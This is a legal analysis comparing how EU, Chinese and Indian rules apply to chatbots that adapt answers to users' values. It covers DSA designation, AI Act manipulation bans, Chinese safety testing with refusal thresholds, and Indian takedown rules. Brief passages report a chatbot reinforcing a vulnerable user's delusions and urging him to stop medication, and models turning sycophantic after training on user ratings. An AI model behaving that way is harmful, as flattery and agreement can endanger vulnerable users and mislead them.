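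Lorente and Gardhouse, who published before the designation, favor the broadest coverage. They would count all ChatGPT users because the system determines automatically when to search and does so for about 46% of queries. They would also include answers that involve no search, because a model retrieves knowledge stored in its parameters much as a search engine retrieves entries from an index. They think excluding such answers would put form over substance. They also consider ChatGPT partly an online platform because of its public custom GPTs, and want OpenAI's risk assessment to cover that part too.

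Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi also argue for a functional reading in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), but they base their case on ChatGPT's search function. They argue that ChatGPT scans websites for the user and gives sources on request, and that Article 3(j) doesn't require a list of links. They note that when the Commission fined X in December 2025, it looked at substance over formal labels to decide who counted as a "provider". When they wrote in February, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. They treat search as separable from the rest of the product, so they say little about ordinary chat.

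Both articles cite personalization as evidence that search engines and chatbots are hosting services, because they store what users type in order to tailor later results. If that is right, a memory feature helps bring a chatbot under the DSA.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) are more cautious in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, written after the decision. They describe the 159.1 million search users as only part of ChatGPT's EU audience and leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not the messaging. But Article 34 requires companies to assess the risks of a designated service "and its related systems", and they see a case for treating chat as a related system of search.

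Their argument is more convincing than the claim that every answer is a search. A model that answers from its parameters consults no websites, so it doesn't meet the definition in Article 3(j). The AI Act's Recital 119, which Lorente and Gardhouse cite in support, describes a chatbot that performs searches. Under Recital 15 of the DSA, when only some of a company's services fall within the act, its rules apply only to those. Memory is a stronger candidate for a related system than chat as a whole, because the same stored profile can shape answers with and without a search. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable, but how far that power extends will probably become clear only when the Commission uses it or a court reviews it.

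Grok falls under the DSA on a different basis, because it operates inside X, which the Commission had already designated as a platform. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on January 26, 2026. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Chatbots that give the same answers can therefore fall into different legal categories.

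### What the DSA requires of a personalized chatbot

Articles 34 and 35 restrain personalization indirectly. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, which could well include a major upgrade to memory. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and minors. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

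Lorente and Gardhouse describe how these risks might arise in a chatbot. It can generate illegal material on demand and adapt it to the user's intent and level of understanding, even though it has no followers or reposts. It also gives one coherent answer where a search engine would show several sources, which discourages people from comparing views. Their argument about illegal content is stronger for some offenses than for others. Instructions for fraud may be unlawful however few people read them, but if a private denial essay breaks no national law, it isn't illegal content under Article 3(h). Such essays would become an illegal-content risk once users began to publish them in large numbers. The risks to fundamental rights and public debate don't depend on illegality, so OpenAI would have to consider them even for private chats, if the duties cover those chats at all.

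Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 forbids a model from following its user's politics. A company could respond to the risks by removing inferred political views from memory, showing users when a stored belief has influenced an answer, or testing the model with simulated extremist profiles. Article 34 requires the risk assessment to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state, so tests in English alone would not be enough to show how ChatGPT answers users in Germany. Article 35 requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, so a blanket ban on political personalization would need its own justification.

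Outsiders will have some ways to check on designated services, which must pay for independent audits every year. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that approved researchers can request data under Article 40 to study systemic risks. The article also gives other researchers access to public data, but this is of limited use here because personalized answers mostly stay in private chats. Penalties can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they take time to impose. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

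Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires every intermediary, whatever its size, to be diligent, objective and proportionate when it applies the restrictions in its terms of service to information that users provide. The intermediary must also have regard for users' rights, including freedom of expression. If OpenAI deleted a custom GPT that argues for Taiwan's independence, the maker could object that the company had ignored their freedom of expression. Companies may still set their own restrictions, and the article gives nobody a right to a personalized answer.

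It may also cover a refusal to write something, depending on whether the answer counts as the provider's text or the user's information. If the answer is the provider's text, a refusal restricts nothing that the user has provided. If the answer is the user's information, as providers would like to argue under Article 6, a refusal looks more like a restriction on the user's expression. A provider that attributes an essay to the user when facing prosecution can't easily claim authorship when a user complains about a refusal.

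Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria those systems use to select and rank information, along with any options for changing them. If a platform has several ranking options, it must let users switch between them at any time. The article permits personalization and doesn't require platforms to create an alternative to it. It applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. If public custom GPTs form a platform, as Lorente and Gardhouse believe, the article would cover the directory that ranks them.

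Article 38, which applies to very large search engines, requires each recommender system to have at least one option that isn't based on profiling as the GDPR defines it. Users may keep the profiled version. Bassini notes that the effect on chatbots depends on where a recommender system exists inside one, and that a broad answer could significantly affect a business built on adapting to its users.

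The DSA's definition of a recommender system covers automated systems that suggest specific information to users or decide its order and prominence, including in response to a search. Choosing which websites to cite and which to put first fits this definition fairly well. Writing an essay in line with the user's convictions fits less well, because the system creates information rather than ranking it. The definition also refers only to systems "used by an online platform", although Article 38 expressly includes search engines. A court would probably avoid a reading that made Article 38 inapplicable to search engines, but it could still limit the duty to the selection of sources.

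If Article 38 does cover the answers themselves, a switch that turns off memory would largely satisfy it. Following an explicit instruction may not count as profiling, so a product's non-profiling mode could drop the inferred profile but keep custom instructions. Users would then keep most of the personalization to their values that they have knowingly chosen.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, regardless of a service's size or whether it counts as a search engine. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) separately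 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and violations have been punishable since August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not suspend the bans.

Value personalization will rarely meet all these conditions. A user who asks for a one-sided essay on Taiwan knows that it is one-sided, and reading it doesn't usually lead to significant harm. Even the Holocaust denial essay doesn't manipulate the user who asked for it, however offensive it is to others. According to the AI Act's preamble, lawful persuasion such as ordinary advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

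The risk is greater when a system uses a profile in ways the user can't see. Suppose a chatbot infers that someone is lonely and distrusts doctors, and uses both to talk them out of a treatment they need. Lorente and Gardhouse recount a case reported in the *New York Times* in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. The harm was serious, but a regulator would still have to show that the system used a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A model may cause the same harm because it learned to agree with people who rated agreement highly, even if no one designed it to manipulate them. It is uncertain whether Article 5 covers that.

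## China: required values and approval before release

Chinese law forbids a wider range of statements than European law does, and it names values that every AI service offered to the public must uphold. European law leaves a chatbot's politics to the provider and the user, apart from the statements it forbids. In China, providers of influential services have to test their models against the required values and file the results with the authorities. A chatbot there therefore has to consider both the state's values and the user's, and put the state's first where they conflict.

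The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They are administrative rules, and China still has no general AI statute. In its legislative plan for 2026, the government promises to speed up work on one but gives no timetable, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

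### Values and prohibitions in the Interim Measures

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English translation, exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank could therefore give its staff an internal assistant that adapts to each employee's outlook without falling under the Interim Measures, although other laws would still apply. Regulators added this exemption after a public consultation on an earlier draft that lacked it.

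Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to services that the public can use, and they cover even a chat that only one person will ever read. The German and French offenses of Holocaust denial, by contrast, apply only when someone makes the text public.

Article 4 requires both the provision and the use of generative AI to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". These are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The Interim Measures don't define them. The same clause goes on to list content that other laws and regulations prohibit:

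- calls to subvert the state or overthrow socialism;
- threats to the country's security and interests, and damage to its image;
- incitement to separatism, and content that undermines national unity or social stability;
- support for terrorism or extremism;
- promotion of violence, obscenity, or hatred of and discrimination against ethnic groups;
- false or harmful information.

Some of these are much vaguer than a European speech offense. A developer can usually tell whether a sentence denies the Holocaust, but will find it hard to predict whether one harms a nation's image. Article 4 also requires measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, religion, sex, age and other grounds, and protects people's reputation and privacy.

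It is unclear how much "uphold" demands. Read literally, the duty would apply to every answer, even a recipe, which has little to do with patriotism or the rule of law. A more workable reading is that an answer must not contradict the values. China's official testing standard mostly takes this approach, since its category for core socialist values covers content that *violates* them. The eight items in that category closely follow the list of prohibited content in Article 4. In testing, then, the duty to uphold values becomes largely another set of prohibitions.

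But some of the positive duty remains. Article 5 encourages providers to generate content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". A 2024 testing document told them to check what users type in every conversation to guide the model toward positive content. The testing rules also require a model to answer most questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't comply by making the model avoid those subjects.

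### What providers and users have to do

Article 9 makes providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content", whereas the European Union hasn't settled whether a provider counts as the author of its chatbot's output. Older Chinese rules on online content separated producers from the platforms that carry their work, but a chatbot provider now has the duties of both, even if the user dictated every claim. These are duties to regulators, and Article 9 doesn't determine who owes damages to an injured person or who is guilty of a crime.

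Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities. The 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain a model, but the final version sets no deadline.

If a model wrote something illegal because a memory entry recorded the user's beliefs, retraining the shared model might not fix the problem, since the fault may lie in the stored profile. The provider would probably also have to delete the entry or prevent the model from using it on that subject. A system that learned a separate set of numbers for each user, as in the *PRISM-X* experiment, might need many separate corrections.

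The Interim Measures place most duties on providers alone, including those on training data, security assessments and cooperation with inspectors. Users must also comply with Article 4, because it covers "provision and use". Article 18 gives them the right to report a service that breaks the rules.

The Interim Measures set no separate fine for users and mostly rely on providers to act against them. A provider that discovers someone using the service for illegal activities must take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the account. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Under Article 21, conduct that breaks public security or criminal law leads to penalties under those laws.

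These rules give little protection to a user who loses an account. Article 15 requires providers to handle complaints from the public, but the Interim Measures don't give suspended users a specific right of appeal. In the EU, by contrast, Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires providers to consider freedom of expression when they restrict what users provide.

### How a chatbot gets approved

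Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures don't define the phrase, but it almost certainly covers a general chatbot that discusses current affairs with the public. In practice, filing can work more like approval than notification, because a provider that wants to serve users in China may first need to pass an assessment by the authorities, as DLA Piper notes.

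The details come from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated TC260's 2024 document, TC260-003, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 and keeps the same main figures. CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but according to its text, this one supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider would be unwise to ignore it.

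Together, the two documents and the filing rules describe roughly this procedure:

1. The provider builds a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and three banks of test questions.
2. It puts samples of the questions to the model, or hires an outside evaluator to do so.
3. It writes a report with a result and evidence for each requirement. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal review must sign an in-house report.
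4. It submits the report with its filing. The algorithm filing also describes the service, the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it.
5. After launch, it updates the keywords every week and the questions every month, and assesses the model again after important upgrades.

The question banks cover 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest deal with commercial violations, other people's rights, and reliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The table gives the figures for the three tests.

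| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on the values and discrimination risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

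These figures don't all have the same force. In the 2025 standard, the 90% pass rate is a requirement in the main text, while the bank sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The 2024 document stated all three rates as requirements but only recommended the total sizes of the banks. It also allowed a report to conclude that a service only partly met the requirements, if the report explained why.

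Suppose a provider tests a new model. Human reviewers read its answers to 1,000 questions and find one of the 31 risks in 80 of them. The model refuses 291 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, but also 21 of the 300 that it should answer:

$$\frac{1000-80}{1000}=92\% \qquad \frac{291}{300}=97\% \qquad \frac{21}{300}=7\%$$

The model passes the first two tests and fails the third. To pass, it can refuse at most 15 lawful questions, so the provider has to eliminate at least six of those refusals. Making the model less cautious in general might also lead it to answer questions it should refuse, and it can answer at most six more of those without falling below 95%. A model that refused everything would fail the third test completely, despite doing very well on the first two.

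The samples are small enough for luck to matter. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of lawful questions on average would pass on about one random sample in ten. Providers also write their own questions. The minimums for each risk total 1,130 (50 questions for each of the 17 values and discrimination risks, and 20 for each of the other 14), so the provider can choose what the remaining 870 cover.

The limit on refusals makes the Chinese system unusual. In most countries, refusing to answer is legally the safest thing a chatbot can do, but in China a model that avoids every question about the country's history or political system risks failing its assessment. It has to answer nearly all of them without endangering the state's interests or image. This requirement is the closest the system comes to dictating what a model must say.

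The 90% pass rate doesn't make the other 10% of answers legal. Article 4 has no such allowance, and a provider that discovers an illegal answer must act on it even if the model passed every test.

Neither document expressly requires providers to repeat the tests with different user profiles. A model could pass with a blank account and behave differently once it has stored a user's political views. Monitoring during use partly fills this gap, since the 2025 standard requires providers to screen what users type, which would cover custom instructions. Under the 2024 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending service to a user who entered three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in one day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set the threshold, which it must announce to users.

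In a note on its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how intensely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### User tags and the off switch

China regulated personalization before it regulated chatbots. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. One of their aims, stated in Article 1, is to carry forward the "Socialist core value view" (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022).

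The provisions cover algorithms that generate or synthesize content, as well as those for personalized recommendation, ranking and search, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun. They are therefore more likely than the Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems to cover a chatbot's answers, since those rules are written for services that suggest or rank information.

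Users can turn off algorithmic recommendation or ask for a service that doesn't target their personal characteristics. The provider must make the switch convenient and stop the recommendations immediately when someone uses it. It must also explain the basics of how the system works. The Chinese rule applies to providers of any size, whereas the EU requires only very large platforms and search engines to offer an option without profiling. A chatbot provider could probably comply with a switch that turns off memory and inferred preferences, but users couldn't use it to opt out of core socialist values.

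Many recommendation systems describe each user with short labels called tags, such as "football" or "new parent". The 2022 provisions let users delete the tags used to target them. Article 10 also forbids providers from recording illegal or harmful information as a user's tag or interest and then recommending content based on it.

A memory entry such as "supports Taiwan's independence" is much like a tag. If Article 10 applies to it, the provider may not use it to shape what the user sees, even with the separate consent that the Personal Information Protection Law may require. But if the user's request counts as illegal activity, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to keep the relevant records and report the activity, so a Chinese provider may have to document a political belief that it isn't allowed to use for personalization.

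### Chatbots with a simulated personality

The newest rules are interim measures on humanlike interactive AI, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on April 10, 2026, and which took effect on July 15 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The measures cover AI companions and similar services offered to the public in mainland China that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless the service also involves continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

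A general chatbot can move into this category. Someone may use it for spreadsheets and later for comfort after a breakup, and keeping the breakup in the chatbot's memory makes the interaction more continuous. A provider that adds a companion feature to an existing service must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users also needs an assessment.

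Article 8 repeats most of the prohibitions in the Interim Measures and adds others, such as illegal religious activities, incitement of confrontation between groups, and "historical nihilism". Chinese officials use the last term for accounts of the past that reject or belittle the Communist Party's version. Article 8 also bans content that violates core socialist values, and Article 11 requires training data to conform to them.

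The December 2025 draft went further in some respects. Its content bans applied to users as well as providers, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025), while the final Article 8 addresses providers. The draft also required training data to embody traditional Chinese culture, as Heise's *China* reported, but the final Article 11 omits this requirement.

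Two prohibitions in Article 8 directly concern personalization. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' legitimate interests. Ordinary agreement, such as a companion sharing a user's love of opera, violates neither ban, but encouraging a lonely user to give up on their friends might. The ban on excessive catering addresses the sycophancy that *PRISM-X* found in models trained on user ratings.

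China's ban on manipulation resembles the EU's, but it can apply even if the provider didn't use a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. It may therefore be easier to apply to a model that learned to exploit a user's weaknesses without being designed to.

The measures also require some adaptation to the individual. Providers must recognize when a user is in extreme distress and respond with calming content. They must switch minors to a special mode and may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. Article 9, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires content controls that suit the type and size of the service and the characteristics of its users. Under Article 16, users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from those histories.

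The fines are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The range is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would cost much more for a popular app.

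### The essay on Taiwan

The second test request, for a one-sided essay supporting Taiwan's independence, is lawful in Germany and France. In mainland China, the provider would almost certainly have to refuse it, even if the user plans to keep the essay private.

The essay falls under Article 4's prohibition on inciting separatism or undermining national unity. "Undermining national unity" is much broader than incitement. If the article covered only incitement, the user would have a serious defense that making an argument isn't the same as inciting anyone, especially in a private chat. The testing standard lists the same two phrases as a safety risk and requires models to refuse questions that obviously induce illegal content.

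The provider may have to do more than refuse. If it treats the request as illegal activity, Article 14 requires it to act against the user, for example with a warning, and to report the activity. A single request for an essay might not count as illegal activity, and the Interim Measures don't specify when a request does. The provider could also suspend a user for repeated requests under its own thresholds.

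Other requests about Taiwan would have different results:

| Request from a user in mainland China | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A persuasive essay for independence | The model must refuse, whatever the user believes |
| A persuasive essay against independence | The model may write it and adapt it to the user |
| A question about Taiwan's geography or history | The model should answer, within the limits of Article 4 |
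| An even-handed essay with the best arguments on both sides | Risky, because half of the essay would make the prohibited case |

The entries are inferred from the rules, and they show that the law treats the two political views unequally. A user who opposes independence can get an essay that appeals to their own values, but a user who supports it can't get even an impersonal essay in its favor. A company that required its AI to present several viewpoints on contentious questions, as some do elsewhere, would have to drop that policy for this subject.

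The user's location also matters. The Chinese term for the territory in Article 2 excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a translator's note in CSET's 2024 translation. The Interim Measures as worded therefore don't apply to a separate service that a Chinese company runs for people in Taipei, although the company may have other reasons to keep the same restrictions. Article 20 covers foreign services that reach users in the mainland. If one breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

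How the rules apply to the other two test requests is less clear. None of them mentions Holocaust denial, but the essay could count as false and harmful information or as promoting ethnic hatred. The 2025 standard also requires technical measures to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", which a denial essay contradicts. The religious sketch might count as discrimination based on belief, depending largely on whether it mocked the revered figure or the people who revere him. Privacy would not be a defense under the Interim Measures in either case.

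### Is value personalization lawful in China?

Chinese law could be read to forbid value personalization altogether. Article 4 applies to the use of AI as well as its provision, so a user can't consent to an exception. The twelve core values also extend well beyond politics to include integrity, dedication and friendship. If every answer has to uphold all twelve, a model could hardly ever follow the user's outlook instead of the state's on a moral question.

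The rules are hard to reconcile with this reading. The 2022 provisions let users turn personalization off, which would make little sense if providers couldn't lawfully offer it. The 2026 measures prohibit *excessive* catering to users that causes dependence, which implies that some catering is acceptable. If the duty to uphold values mostly means not violating them, as the testing standard suggests, many different answers to a moral question can comply.

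Value personalization is therefore probably lawful within a narrower range than in Europe. Style, language and practical needs are the easiest cases. A model can also take account of many personal convictions. For example, it could draw on Buddhist ideas about duty when advising a Buddhist user who is deciding whether to move away from an aging parent. Article 4 gives this some support because it forbids discrimination by faith.

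This range includes political values that agree with official positions, as the essay against independence shows. Some values that seem purely personal, however, could cause trouble. Many young people in China have embraced "lying flat", or rejecting ambition and overwork. Career advice that follows this outlook fits poorly with "dedication", although it doesn't obviously fall under any of Article 4's prohibitions. A cautious provider might have the model add some encouragement to work hard.

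This conclusion is an inference, because none of these rules explicitly mentions adapting answers to a user's values. Officials could interpret the core values more strictly without rewriting the rules.

### The official reasons and the objections

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. Article 3 gives development and security equal emphasis. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a CAC official gave more specific reasons for the 2026 measures: possible harm to minors, threats to the security of online information, risks to people's health and safety, and deeper ethical problems.

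Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳, 2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a fuller defense in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defense"), which compares the draft of the 2026 measures with laws on AI companions in New York and California. According to Xin, the American approach treats AI as a value-neutral tool. Users decide what kind of relationship to have with it and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Xin describes the Chinese approach as starting from the user's vulnerability. It emphasizes building values into the design of AI and treats the risks as social as well as individual.

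Part of this argument is persuasive, because models aren't value-neutral. Developers choose the training data, the defaults and the company limits. But that doesn't mean the state should choose the values instead, or use the same rules to protect lonely users and to suppress arguments about Taiwan. A government could ban manipulative companions and still let adults read a political essay they asked for. Xin's comparison concerns artificial intimacy, where the case for protecting users is strongest, and is much less convincing as a defense of political restrictions.

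Some critics within China accept the aims but find the rules imprecise. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the 2026 measures need better definitions, leave the position of the regulated companies unclear and identify vulnerable people by too crude a standard. They would combine a general definition with a list of examples, separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, and consider a user's mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. Assessing mental condition might protect people better than using categories based on age, but a provider would have to infer even more about each user.

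Other Chinese legal scholars argue that the 2023 rules place too heavy a burden on providers by making one company responsible both as the producer of content and as the service that carries it, and that this could hold back the industry. Providers shape the answers through training, which is a good reason to give them some responsibility. The objection is stronger when a user has deliberately steered the model toward an illegal answer, because the provider then bears most of the duties for something the user largely caused.

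Foreign critics more often object to the censorship itself. In its note on the 2024 document, CSET writes that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognized internationally, but that the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's "tightly censored" internet. For individual users, this objection matters more than the complaints about definitions. Clearer rules would help providers predict which answers are illegal, but a user who asks for the case for Taiwan's independence still wouldn't get it.

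## India: conditional immunity and fast removal orders

The Indian government mostly intervenes after publication. It has no list of values that a chatbot must uphold, and it doesn't require providers to test their models on political questions before release. An essay arguing for Taiwan's independence breaks no specific Indian law, though a provider in mainland China would almost certainly have to refuse to write it. Online services have immunity for what their users say if they meet certain conditions, which since February 2026 have included obeying removal orders within three hours. Lawmakers designed this system for websites that store other people's posts, and it is a poor fit for a chatbot that writes a new text for each user.

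### From the Constitution to the content list

Article 19 of the Constitution gives citizens freedom of speech, but Article 19(2) allows reasonable restrictions by law on eight grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offense. Falsehood isn't one of them. India has no specific offense of Holocaust denial, so the essay in the first test request would probably be criminal only if it also stirred up hatred against a group.

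India's speech prohibitions come from ordinary laws rather than Article 19(2) itself, above all from the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the colonial one in July 2024. Section 196 punishes promoting enmity or hatred between groups on grounds such as religion, caste or language. Section 299 punishes insulting a religion or its beliefs with the "deliberate and malicious intention" of outraging believers. Each offence normally carries up to three years in prison. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld the older version of Section 299 because it did not punish careless or unintended insults.

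Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, India's safe harbor, shields an intermediary from liability for third-party information. According to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), the intermediary qualifies only if it exercises due diligence and does not initiate a transmission, select its recipients or modify its contents. It loses the protection if it helps commit an unlawful act or fails to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice.

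The 2021 IT Rules define due diligence. Under rule 3(1)(b), intermediaries must make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing several types of content, including:

- obscene material and content that invades someone's privacy;
- promotion of enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence;
- deliberate misinformation and impersonation;
- threats to India's unity, security, public order or relations with other countries;
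- anything else that violates a law in force.

The list covers some speech that is not a crime. A person can share a false claim without committing any offense, but a platform that makes no effort to prevent misinformation risks losing its immunity. The list also covers insults to other nations, and an official could try to apply that provision to an essay hostile to China.

### What counts as synthetically generated information

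On February 10, 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published an amendment to these rules that introduced the category of synthetically generated information (SGI). The amendment took effect ten days later. Commentators have described its scope differently. India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026) reported that the rules require labels on "all AI-generated and synthetic content", which would include a chatbot's essays.

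The official definition is narrower and covers only "audio, visual or audio-visual information", according to the text in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* on Vikaspedia, a government portal. A computer must have created or altered the material so that it appears real, and the material must depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to mistake for a real one. An essay falls outside this definition because it is text, and most essays also don't meet the depiction requirement.

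Text is therefore not SGI. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on February 26, corrected references to the criminal codes but did not change the definition. The ministry's FAQ also describes SGI as synthetic media that can pass for a real person or event, but it has less authority than the gazette because a note in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* states that the FAQ is not a legal document.

Lawyers still differ on how the amendment excludes text. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* lists text-only content among the exceptions for good-faith uses of AI. Fox Mandal's *AI Content MeitY Notifies Much Anticipated IT Amendment Rules* calls the exclusion implied, which fits the wording better because the definition covers only sound and images. On that reading, even a malicious essay is not SGI, whereas it might be if text were excluded only as a good-faith use.

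Some of the confusion probably comes from the October 2025 draft, which referred to "information" in general and so could have covered text. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, was one of the respondents that proposed a new definition, in its *Submission on the Draft amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2025).

Despite the exclusion, the rest of the rules still apply to written answers. The law firm Freshfields notes that existing duties on unlawful text continue to apply. The shorter removal deadlines also cover text. A chatbot provider that counts as an intermediary therefore doesn't have to label an essay its model writes, but it must comply with an order to remove it.

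### Banned and labeled media

An intermediary that offers a tool for making SGI must use technical measures to stop people from creating unlawful material with it. The amendment lists sexual images of children, intimate images made without consent, false documents, and deceptive depictions of what a real person said or did. It also bans SGI that violates any other law, so the offense of insulting a religion applies to generated videos too.

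Lawful SGI needs a prominent label. Where feasible, the provider must also embed lasting metadata or another technical marker, with a unique identifier for the service that produced the file. It may not let users remove the label or the marker. Someone investigating a fake video could then trace it to the service that made it, even if the poster had no connection with that service.

Routine editing is exempt if it doesn't distort the meaning. According to ThePrint, the ministry's examples include removing background noise, stabilizing a shaky video and transcribing an interview. The exemption also covers preparing documents and teaching materials in good faith.

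Large social media platforms have further duties because they control what reaches the public. They must ask users whether a post contains SGI, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if it does. These duties apply to services that mainly connect users with each other, so they cover Instagram or X more clearly than a private chatbot.

Users who break the rules can lose their accounts. The intermediary must preserve evidence and, in some cases, disclose the user's identity to the authorities or the person who complained. Intermediaries also have to remind users of the rules and penalties at least every three months, as Vikaspedia notes.

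The amendment shortened most of the deadlines:

| What the intermediary must do | Earlier limit | Limit since February 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a court order or official notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or altered images of a person | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Act on other complaints that seek removal under rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
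| Resolve a general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit starts with an order or notice. An ordinary user who finds a text offensive can't trigger it by complaining to the company.

### Is a chatbot provider an intermediary?

The IT Act defines an intermediary in relation to "any particular electronic records", as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record on another person's behalf or provides a service for that record. This lets a court classify a chatbot's functions separately. A provider is probably an intermediary for a prompt it stores or a document the user uploads. The model's answer is harder to classify because no other person supplied it.

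Section 79 fits answers even less well. The user starts the exchange and is the only recipient, so a provider can argue that it neither initiated the transmission nor selected the receiver. But the provider's system writes the answer, so the provider will struggle to argue that it left the user's information unmodified.

The government has declined to say in general whether chatbots are intermediaries. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked whether they are, and whether the government would distinguish systems that find other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, replied that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He announced no separate guidelines.

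The February amendment regulates intermediaries whose own tools create SGI, so the ministry evidently thought that a service could generate media and still be an intermediary. This gives providers a modest argument for immunity. The amendment also clarifies that intermediaries don't lose immunity by removing unlawful content, even with automated tools. But it doesn't give the same assurance about creating content, and ministry rules can't extend immunity beyond what Parliament wrote in the Act.

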